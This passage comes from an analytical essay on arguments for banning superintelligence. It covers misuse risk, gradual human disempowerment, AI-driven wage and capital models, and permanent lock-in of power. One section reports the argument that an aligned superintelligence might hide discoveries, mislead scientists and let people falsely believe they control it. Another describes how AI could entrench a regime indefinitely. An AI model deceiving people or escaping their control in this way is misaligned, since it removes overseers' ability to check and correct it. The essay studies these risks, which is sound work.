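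Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, and countries have no reliable way of solving global problems when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

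He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1:** destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilisation.
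- **Type-2a:** a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, as they would if a nuclear first strike could safely disarm the enemy.
- **Type-2b:** a great many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as would happen with a far worse version of global warming.
- **Type-0:** a technology devastates civilisation by accident, because it carries a risk that nobody noticed.

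The misuse argument is mostly about Type-1 vulnerabilities, though an obedient superintelligence could also create a Type-2a vulnerability by finding a way for a government to get around its rival's nuclear deterrent. Nielsen's recipes for ruin are an extreme case of Type-1, since Bostrom also counts technologies that are expensive and difficult. In 2026 Nielsen suggested asking how vulnerable the world is rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 nobody could have threatened humanity's existence, but by 1960 the great powers plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now makes world-changing destruction plausible for much smaller groups.

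Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing what people want, policing people so closely that they can't carry out an attack, and governing the world well enough to make every state cooperate.

He thinks it would be a catastrophe to stop all invention, but sensible to give up particularly dangerous lines of research and to speed up protective technologies relative to destructive ones. If destroying things remains easier than protecting them, this may only delay disaster.

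He has little hope of changing people's motives. Even halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose a new technology lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, and the number they could kill is equally likely to fall within any tenfold range between a million and the whole world population. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if they would otherwise have caused between one and two times the damage needed to devastate it. There are about 3.9 tenfold steps between a million people and eight billion, and a factor of two is 0.3 of a step, so halving the number of attackers saves civilisation in only about 8% of cases.

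The remaining options are policing and global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in if it finds any. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. A world authority would make reluctant countries take part. He thinks this combination would protect against most vulnerabilities, but warns that it could keep despots in power, and that political progress might end for good if the wrong people captured a world government. He doesn't say whether the world should accept these risks in exchange for the protection.

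Banning superintelligence would mean giving up one dangerous line of research, which is moderate compared with making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

### Many groups with small chances

Most groups that want to cause a catastrophe will fail. But as Bostrom notes, if each of many actors has some independent chance of doing something, the chance that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows.

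Suppose N hostile groups each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The world gets through T years only if all N groups fail every year, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(NT).

Let p be 0.0001, or one in 10,000, and let T be 50 years. The world then has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe if there are 10 hostile groups, about 61% if there are 100, and under 1% if there are 1,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real values of N and p. But they show that if ten times as many hostile groups get access to superintelligence, each group's chance of success has to fall to about a tenth of what it was to keep the world equally safe.

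The groups could be very small. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people today. If each of 8,000 people had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the world would have a 96% chance of avoiding one for 50 years. If superintelligence made each of them a thousand times as likely to succeed, the world's chance would be practically zero.

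One of the strong assumptions in these calculations is that p never changes, which means that defences never improve. Suppose there are 1,000 groups and p starts at 0.0001 but falls by 10% every year. The chance of getting through 50 years is then about 37% instead of under 1%. It stays at almost 37% over any longer period, because most of the danger comes in the first couple of decades. But p could also rise if AI helped attackers more than defenders.

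The formula also treats the groups as independent, but a cheap way to destroy the world exists either for all of them or for none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none exists, in which case p is zero for everyone, and a 50% chance that p is 0.0002. The average is still 0.0001, but the chance that the world survives 1,000 groups for 50 years is now about 50%, because survival is almost certain if no such technology exists and very unlikely otherwise. Failed attacks can also make the groups less independent, but in a way that lowers the risk, since a near miss may lead the police to the other groups.

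The argument can't show that catastrophe is nearly certain unless we already know that the world is vulnerable. But a 50% chance of catastrophe, or even a much smaller one, would still be an excellent reason not to hand out superintelligence freely.

### What it would cost for AI to refuse

If every superintelligence were value-aligned, hostile groups would get no help from one and would be much less likely to succeed. A value-aligned superintelligence might also be good at recognising danger before anyone else did. Even human scientists sometimes do this. Nielsen cites researchers who abandoned work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, after concluding that the bacteria could cause mass extinctions.

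Nielsen still doubts that every system would refuse, because he thinks others will build superintelligences with different aims unless the organisation with the first aligned one achieves "totalitarian dominance". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a single system might end up in charge, and that aligning it would then be the most important goal. Nielsen agrees that alignment would matter in that case, but still considers it a subsidiary goal. However, an organisation that can stop everyone else from building a superintelligence has the kind of unchecked power that makes people worry about coups.

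If valuable discoveries are often dual-use, AIs that reliably refused to help with weapons would also have to withhold a great deal of science. A reply to Nielsen, interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, argues that a superintelligence that maximised human welfare might conceal a breakthrough and mislead scientists so that they wouldn't make it themselves. It would hold a monopoly on dangerous capabilities, like a virtuous state. It might also let people believe they were in charge, because they like to feel that they are. The post concludes that a well-aligned superintelligence would treat us as pets.

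A superintelligence with good values might be more honest than that. It could tell us it had found something too dangerous to share, and roughly why, as a human scientist might. We accept some secrecy from institutions because we can question the people who run them and, if necessary, replace those people. But it would be much harder to question a superintelligence about a discovery nobody else understands. So value alignment can answer the misuse argument only if people are willing to let an AI decide what they may know.

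### What knowledge can't supply

People also need materials, equipment and practical skill to build a weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. Nielsen reports that this prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

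The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, also suggests that knowledge isn't enough. By the mid-1990s it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, including some experts in science and technology. Nielsen cites the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands, a tiny fraction of what its leaders wanted. But Nielsen argues that Aum was unusually competent for a group of this kind, and that superintelligence could make many more groups competent. An obedient superintelligence could explain why each attempt failed, which would make it much more useful to them than a library.

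Governments can tighten these bottlenecks. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. He also wants better background checks for people in some laboratories and a stronger biological weapons treaty. These measures would help against every attacker, including those who don't use AI, and none requires a ban on superintelligence.

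But bottlenecks only work while attackers need something scarce. Controls on materials would be useless against a weapon made from common ingredients, like Bostrom's imaginary bomb. Nielsen assumes that a superintelligence could also act in the physical world, so it might do the laboratory work itself and find a substitute for anything scarce. A cyberattack doesn't require scarce materials. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that anyone could soon destroy a city with a chatbot's help, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone could do it with a superintelligence and ten years to try.

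### Building the defences first

Defenders would have superintelligence too. A government could use an aligned system to invent vaccines, repair insecure software and find plotters, and would probably have far more computing power than any cult.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up defensive technology, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He favours defences that don't put a central authority in control of everyone else. Cleaning the air in buildings, for example, protects people from disease without giving anyone power over them. Nielsen is sympathetic but does not see how this approach would solve the whole problem.

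Nielsen compares protecting society from the means of mass destruction to protecting it from fire. Anyone can start a fire for almost nothing, and he points out that we deal with this through fire codes, safer materials, alarms and fire brigades, not by making matches that won't burn the wrong things. He cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost about $55 billion to fire. That is about five dollars of protection for every dollar of damage, even after thousands of years of experience with fire. A society could protect itself against engineered diseases in the same way. Nielsen observes that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property, so society might even be able to secure every building if people were frightened enough.

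This would take a long time, however. A superintelligence might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to pay for millions of them and persuade landlords to fit them. Companies won't necessarily do this unprompted. Nielsen explains that the market has made flying very safe because an airline suffers at once when its planes crash, but that it is much worse at preventing harm that appears slowly or affects strangers. He expects many of the dangers of superintelligence to be like this. Preventing them would require new laws and institutions, which usually develop more slowly than technology.

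People who think defence will keep up can point out that humanity has usually allowed new technologies and dealt successfully with their problems as they arose, as it did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nielsen grants that this has worked for thousands of innovations and expects it to keep working in the short term. It works less well when a danger arrives suddenly. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives.

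If defences need more time, that supports delaying superintelligence until they are ready, not banning it permanently. A permanent ban would also deprive the defenders of their most capable helper, and human scientists might still discover a technology that by default destroys civilization, without help from AI.

### Few operators or many

The simplest way to prevent misuse is to let fewer people use superintelligence. In the earlier calculation, reducing the number of hostile groups with access from 1,000 to 10 raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from under 1% to 95%. A developer could keep the model on guarded computers, vet its customers and monitor their requests.

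Controlling a model's parameters might not protect people forever, because it works only until somebody else can build an equivalent model. Nielsen argues that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, which spread, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took a large team and a lot of money to build, but within a few years small open-source groups were getting better results on modest budgets.

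Restricting access, as long as it works, strengthens the coup argument. Nobody outside the small group with access could resist that group, and the people who vet customers and read their requests would learn a great deal about everyone else. Giving everyone superintelligence, as Naam would like to do with powerful AI generally, might make a dictatorship harder to establish by creating many operators of about equal strength, but those operators would include every member of the apocalyptic residual.

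Nielsen has moved between these positions. In 2023 he accepted that open-source AI could spread power in healthy ways in the short term, but argued that it would make things worse in the long term by giving people too much power. By 2025 he tentatively favoured open-source AI, partly because outsiders can test it more thoroughly, though he said he had low confidence in this view.

As a compromise, most people could have a limited version of the AI, and several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone used the full one. Bostrom suggests something similar for surveillance, a system that works only with several parties' permission and shows officials only what they need. Nielsen likes the idea of using encryption to check DNA orders without revealing customers' legitimate research. But he says nobody yet knows how to build surveillance that reliably keeps people safe without giving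 too much power to those who run it. Until someone does, these compromises depend on whoever holds the full version being honest and on the independent bodies staying independent.

A ban avoids the choice between few operators and many by allowing none. If nobody has a superintelligence, a cult can't use one to build a weapon and a president can't use one to stay in office. Restricting access to a trusted group can't offer both protections, which is the best reason in the misuse argument for preferring a ban to licensing.

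How much a ban would help depends on how much of the danger comes from superintelligence rather than weaker systems. Nielsen discusses Evo 2, an AI model of genetics from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation. Its developers tried to make it safe by leaving some viruses out of its training data, but he thinks someone could almost certainly undo this quickly with further training. Evo 2 is nowhere near superintelligent, so governments would still need to control materials and build defences against attackers who use models like it. A ban would give them more time to do so before attackers had better models.

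## The argument that people would lose influence without any seizure of power

People could lose control of their own societies without anyone plotting a coup or wishing them harm. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked, and every operator asked for something ordinary, such as cheaper bookkeeping or quicker planning decisions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could lose influence without any seizure of power. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The systems also can't function without human work and thought, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and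 colleagues think the influence people have from being needed matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

### Why institutions serve people

Businesses cater to ordinary people because they have money to spend, and most of them have it because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work, that money would go to the owners of the AI, and businesses would cater to them instead. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work, but AI may be able to do that work too.

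Employers would have ordinary business reasons to replace people with AI, even if they bore them no ill will. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing. Employing people also means paying payroll taxes and following minimum wage and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. A company that makes a manager check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. And once people expect a machine to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, so employers will need the machine even sooner.

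Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the army, which might overthrow him or stand aside while someone else does. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would have less to lose by ignoring everyone else, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue. It could still hold elections, but ministers might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean, until hardly anyone understood the government's actions well enough to object.

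Culture has depended on people too. An idea spreads only if people adopt it and pass it on, so beliefs that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AIs write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading after the people it harmed are gone. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out something like Sydney in other companies' models. This did little harm. The cultural part of the argument is also the most speculative. As long as people remain the audience, a song that nobody enjoys will struggle to find listeners, even if an AI wrote it.

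These systems can restrain each other, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but companies also influence governments and the public. Tobacco companies spent decades lobbying politicians and shaping public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise spend those profits campaigning for lighter regulation. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. If a government taxes AI and shares out the proceeds, people will have an income again, but they will rely on the government for it, whereas the government used to rely on them.

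Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a worse outcome. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the government does. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever, but who have little influence within the states they live in. In the worse outcome, AI-driven businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. This is a much stronger claim, because governments would have to let their citizens starve in a very rich economy.

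### Obedient machines and powerless people

An operator-aligned AI does what its operator wants, and no AI's operator is humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a society can drift away from human interests even if every AI in it follows its instructions perfectly.

Suppose each of ten companies would gain 3 points by replacing its staff with AI. Each time a company does this, all ten owners lose 1 point each, because they are also citizens and ordinary people in their country now matter a little less. A company that automates gains 3 points and loses 1 from its own decision, so it comes out ahead whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each gains 3 and loses 10, which leaves it 7 points worse off than if none had. If an owner asked an honest AI whether to automate, it would say yes, because holding back would leave the owner 2 points worse off. It might also warn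 that all ten owners would end up worse off overall.

A value-aligned AI might do better by declining some of the work or helping the ten owners agree to keep certain jobs for people. But then the AI would be choosing how much of the economy to leave to people, which is another way for people to lose influence. An AI corrigible to lawful institutions would stop if a parliament objected, but the parliament might not object if most of its budget came from taxes on AI.

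*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because people who have lost their jobs still have votes, at least for some time, and could use them to stop companies from building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but fear that they won't, because the early stages would look like prosperity and any country that held back would fall behind the others.

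### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, look at the same problem from the point of view of those in power. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries with large oil or mineral revenues to improve ordinary people's lives less than countries with more varied economies do. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their reasons to invest in people.

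In an invented example, a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling and later collects $400,000 in taxes from the adult. Even if the government cares only about revenue, the schooling was a good investment. But if an AI would have done the adult's job and generated the taxes anyway, the government has lost $150,000. Under the intelligence curse, a government that cares about children would still pay for schools, but one that cares only about revenue would no longer have a reason to.

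Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, likens artificial general intelligence (AGI) to coal or oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine, because only immensely wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it. The curse could still occur if competition between AI companies prevented that concentration, as Naam expects, because ten competing companies could need as few workers as one.

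### Would anyone still be in charge?

The rulers Drago and Laine worry about would still hold power, but Anthony Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would take it from them too. In *Control Inversion*, he defines meaningful human control over an AI as the ability to understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Part of his case is about AI that resists control, which solving alignment would prevent. But he also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think so much faster and more deeply than people that controlling it would be "either impossible or meaningless".

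Aguirre compares the person in charge to a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. In one of her working days, her staff do ten weeks of work. Any report is out of date by the time she has read it. If she insists on approving everything, the company stalls, so she lets her staff choose what to show her and act on what they think she would say. The staff can be completely loyal and still end up running the company. Aguirre attributes her loss of control to the difference in speed, the limit on how much information she can take in, and the divergence between her goals and the company's, of which alignment removes only the last.

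One reply is that a taxi passenger can decide where to go without knowing how to drive. A loyal superintelligence could likewise bring its owner the few choices she would most want to make and explain them honestly. But its explanations would have to leave out nearly everything, and she could not check whether anything omitted would have changed her mind. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of governance have always presumed that governors and governed are comparable in intellect. Voters can judge a prime minister's excuses partly because the prime minister is about as clever as they are.

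If Aguirre is right, the coup argument is somewhat weaker, because a dictator with a superintelligence would soon be as much of a figurehead as the slow chief executive. Counting both risks in full would therefore be a mistake, though a dictator might still do a lot of damage before losing control. Aguirre concludes that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating, since the winner would not control it for long. His paper doesn't recommend any policy, although the institute he runs campaigns for a ban.

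### What an hour of work would be worth

Economists have started to work out what would happen to pay. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with AGI, which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with computers. (Restrepo is at Yale and also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company.) For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

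X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computing power, and α is the computing power needed to do what one person does in the same time.

Restrepo assumes that α eventually settles at a finite value for every job, including physical work and therapy, so a machine can do any job with enough computing power. He also assumes that total computing power grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay for labor and computing power according to what each adds to output.

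Some work is what he calls a bottleneck, which means that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy is probably an example. Other work, perhaps including live performance, is supplementary, because growth can continue without more of it. He proves that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

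Y = A × (Q + C)

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy, C is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output that one more unit of computing power produces. A worker's wage is then

W = A × c

where c is the computing power needed to replace that worker at the most computationally demanding work they can do. People who do supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than A × c, because otherwise employers would automate their work too. So A × c is a ceiling on everyone's wage.

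For example, suppose computing power rents for $1.25 a unit. Replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes 20 units, and an hour of a nurse's work takes 80. Nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than $25 an hour, because a machine does the same work for that price. The most anyone will pay a nurse is $100. If both used to earn $30, the bookkeeper's pay falls and the nurse's rises, because each hour she works saves a hospital $100 of computing and hospitals compete to hire her.

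With 500 bookkeepers and 500 nurses, C is 50,000 units and wages come to $62,500 an hour. If the economy also has 50,000 units of computing power (Q), it produces $125,000 an hour and the workers get half. Once computing power has grown to 4,950,000 units, the economy produces $6.25 million an hour. Each worker's pay is unchanged, so together they still get $62,500, which is now 1% of the total. Labour's share of income, C/(Q + C), approaches zero as Q grows.

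That could take some time. Restrepo reports an estimate that all the world's computers can together perform about 10^21 operations per second, and uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 for the human brain. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do a person's work, doing the work of eight billion people would take 8,000 to 8 million times the computing power that now exists, or 13 to 23 doublings. If AI needed only a thousandth as much computation, it would take about ten fewer doublings.

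Better software doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling on wages. If it halved the computing power needed for every job, each unit would produce twice as much and rent for twice the price, so the bookkeeper's ceiling would still be $25. Her ceiling would fall if AI improved faster at bookkeeping than at everything else. Restrepo's model contradicts Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has written that the price of labour "will fall toward zero" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

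Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If they added less than that to output where they are, moving them to the zone would increase output. In an efficient economy, they must therefore already add at least that much, and so earn at least that much. In the example, the average wage rises from $30 to $62.50.

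This proof fails if production also needs something scarce. The people in the zone would need farmland and electricity, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because people own the land and would collect the higher rents. The second reason is weaker for tenants, who would have to pay those rents.

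The change may also be abrupt for workers. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, they have time to move between jobs as it spreads. If software is the limit, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn large wage premiums, then lose them suddenly when someone develops a program that can do it.

### Who would own the machines

When computing power earns nearly all the income, its ownership determines who is rich. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think he was wrong about the past because capital, meaning everything productive except labour, needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each piece of it earned less and the workers who used it earned more. This kept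 capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so capital's share would rise towards 100%.

Each household's wealth would then grow according to

K(t) = K(0) × (1 + s × r)^t

where K(0) is its wealth at the start, s is the share of its investment income that it saves, r is its rate of return, and t is the number of years. Suppose one family is ten times as rich as another. The rich family earns 8% and saves three quarters of it, so its wealth grows by 6% a year. The poorer one earns 5% and saves two fifths, so its wealth grows by 2%. After 50 years the rich family is about 68 times as rich as the other.

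If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses, inequality would stop growing, but at a very high level. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and many others have little except a house, which is of no use for building robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95, far above the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

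*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a version of this argument in which AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, so everyone earns the same return and the present ranking of rich and poor never changes. Trammell and Patel think the rich would keep getting better returns, because the fastest-growing companies often stay private and accept money only from large investors.

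All this follows only if machines can replace workers everywhere. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that the forecast also depends on, among other things, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. But more than one model produces the broad result. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which assumes that AI is aligned with people, also finds that the share of income going to computers and robots rises towards 100%.

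### Losing income and losing influence

None of these models shows that people would lose political influence. Labour's share of income can fall to 1% without anyone's wage falling, as in the case of the bookkeepers and nurses. People who earn no wages can also have plenty of influence, as pensioners do.

Influence can also disappear while wages rise. When the nurse earned $30, a hospital without nurses had to close, so a strike was a serious threat. At $100 she earns more, but the hospital can replace her for exactly $100, so it loses nothing if she walks out. Restrepo similarly writes at the end of his paper that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". The conclusion that people would lose political power also requires the claim, made by Kulveit and by Drago and Laine, that those in power listen to people mainly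 because they need them.

A ban on superintelligence would prevent only some of this loss of influence. Aguirre's chief executive loses control because her company is so much faster than she is, a problem specific to superintelligence. Restrepo's model requires only AI that can do people's jobs, which he distinguishes from superintelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill might still cover Restrepo's machines, since it would ban AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. ControlAI's draft is about threats to national security, so it would probably allow a machine that only did everyone's accounts.

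### Could people secure their influence in time?

People who accept most of this argument may still think a society could prepare for superintelligence without banning it. But if people have to fight for a safeguard, their best chance of winning it is while employers and governments still need them.

One proposal is to give everyone a share of the wealth. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main schemes by how much control people would get. A universal basic income gives them cash and leaves the machines with their present owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on everyone's behalf and can vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens themselves. The scheme that gives people the most control would also give each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines, rather like a strike. Trammell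 and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly.

People who make this argument don't think that a basic income is bound to fail. Every developed country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't much need, above all the old, which is good evidence against the claim that governments look after only useful people. But most pensioners used to work, and nearly everyone who pays for them expects to become one. If a few families owned all the robots, they would not expect to become poor, so they would lack that reason to support everyone else. Giving people shares would be safer than giving them payments, although a government that no longer feared its citizens could confiscate the shares too.

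A government could create a wealth fund or hand out shares now, while AI companies still need its permits and its citizens still have jobs and can strike. So this safeguard could be ready in time in a rich democracy with its own AI industry. The prospects are worse elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because most poor countries have grown by making better use of cheap labour. An American fund that paid only Americans would do nothing for Bangladesh, which has little bargaining power even today.

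Votes look like a better safeguard because they don't depend on usefulness. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and democracies already hold elections. *The Intelligence Curse* also recommends bringing institutions closer to ordinary people as AI grows more powerful. But a vote matters only if officials and soldiers act on the result, and automated officials and soldiers would follow their operator's orders. Voters might also get most of their news and opinions from AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that just giving people more direct power would help, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever had gone wrong with the culture. People in a dictatorship would still have to win the right to vote, and each job AI took over would make that harder.

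Another suggestion is to give every citizen an aligned AI to look after their interests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems should have duties like those of a professional adviser, including to be loyal, to be open about what they are doing, and to get informed consent for important decisions. Such an adviser could explain a bill to a voter or notice that a contract was unfair. *What Success Might Look Like* gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who runs a superintelligence laboratory, and her AI assistant Bob, who carries out her plans. Alice can't understand the details of what her company is doing. If she can't, the consent that ordinary citizens give their AIs won't be very informed either.

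Even a brilliant AI adviser can't bargain well for someone who has nothing to offer, and a rich person's adviser could run on far more computing power than a poor person's. A legislature could impose the duties of loyalty in advance, but advisers good enough to keep up with an automated economy would arrive at about the same time as the AI that takes people's jobs.

The last proposal is for laws that reserve certain decisions for people, such as declaring war, sentencing prisoners or amending the constitution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people may not need to approve every act as long as they keep real authority over an AI's objectives, the limits on what it may do, and the procedures for stepping in. That is sensible, because a minister who had to sign 400 decisions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and approval would quickly become a formality.

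People would give up little today by reserving decisions for themselves, since they still make nearly all the important ones, so a legislature could easily pass such a law in time. Keeping it in force would be harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable the work a law keeps from AI, the more people gain by getting around it. A country that kept such a law while its rivals let AI decide might find itself poorer and weaker every year.

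## The argument that the change could not be undone and that nobody has agreed to it

People who want to ban superintelligence often say that a country that handed its government to machines could not take it back if it came to regret the decision, that the machines would be acting on mistaken values, and that nobody would have asked the public beforehand. These objections are separate, although people tend to make them together. A permanent arrangement might be good, a mistake might be easy to fix, and voters could freely choose something both permanent and foolish.

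### How an institution could last a million years

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, because other countries destroyed it. Regimes have also ended when a ruler died, when the army changed sides or when a new technology favoured their rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove nearly all of these causes once it can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

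By one definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run future goes from notably uncertain to much more predictable. This definition doesn't mention whether anyone could reverse the change. A dictator who could free the country tomorrow, but certainly won't, has locked in the dictatorship as far as everyone else is concerned.

Founders who want an institution to last must record their wishes. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of embryo research. With advanced AI, the founders could train a mind on their wishes, discuss hard cases with it for as long as they liked, and store it. When a new dilemma came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

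The record must also survive. Suppose there are n copies, and each bit in each copy has a probability p of flipping in a given year. At the end of the year, the institution compares the copies and resets each bit to whatever the majority show. It loses a bit only if more than half the copies flip together, which has a probability of

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

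where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. If p is 1%, three copies lose a given bit about 0.03% of the time. With 31 copies, the institution could keep a trillion bits for a million years with about a three-in-a-million chance of a single error. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to store them far apart, where one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

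A perfectly stored mind still has to learn about a changing world, and learning can change its values. Finnveden and his co-authors can't rule this out, but they list several precautions. The institution could keep resetting its machines to a state it had tested, have unaltered copies supervise the experienced ones, or give several copies the same evidence in different orders and check whether they agree. If some argument kept turning the machines against the founders' principles, an institution that was worried enough could stop anyone from hearing it, or even end philosophy altogether.

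Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it already dominated the world, it could build loyal machines that far outnumbered everyone else, and watch people closely enough to stop them from arming themselves. It would also have no succession crises, because the machines wouldn't age. That may be the smaller advantage, since the paper cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

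All this requires aligned AI, so solving alignment makes lock-in easier. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate. They think even a trillion years of stability is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere. They claim only that somebody could cause lock-in, and say much less about whether anybody would.

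A government could become permanent without planning to from the start. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and halves that chance in each later one. Its chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10%, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and it would fall eventually. So rulers have to keep getting better at staying in power, and a superintelligent adviser could help them do that.

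MacAskill expects the variance in how good the long-term future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover, though nobody can check such an estimate. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson thinks "forever" isn't at issue because he expects any power that dominated the Earth to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that still seems long enough to worry about.

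Hanson has a more practical objection. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while, and that such a power might itself be hard to remove. A worldwide ban has much the same problem, because it would need an authority able to stop everyone else from building superintelligence. If that authority never ended, it would also be a form of lock-in.

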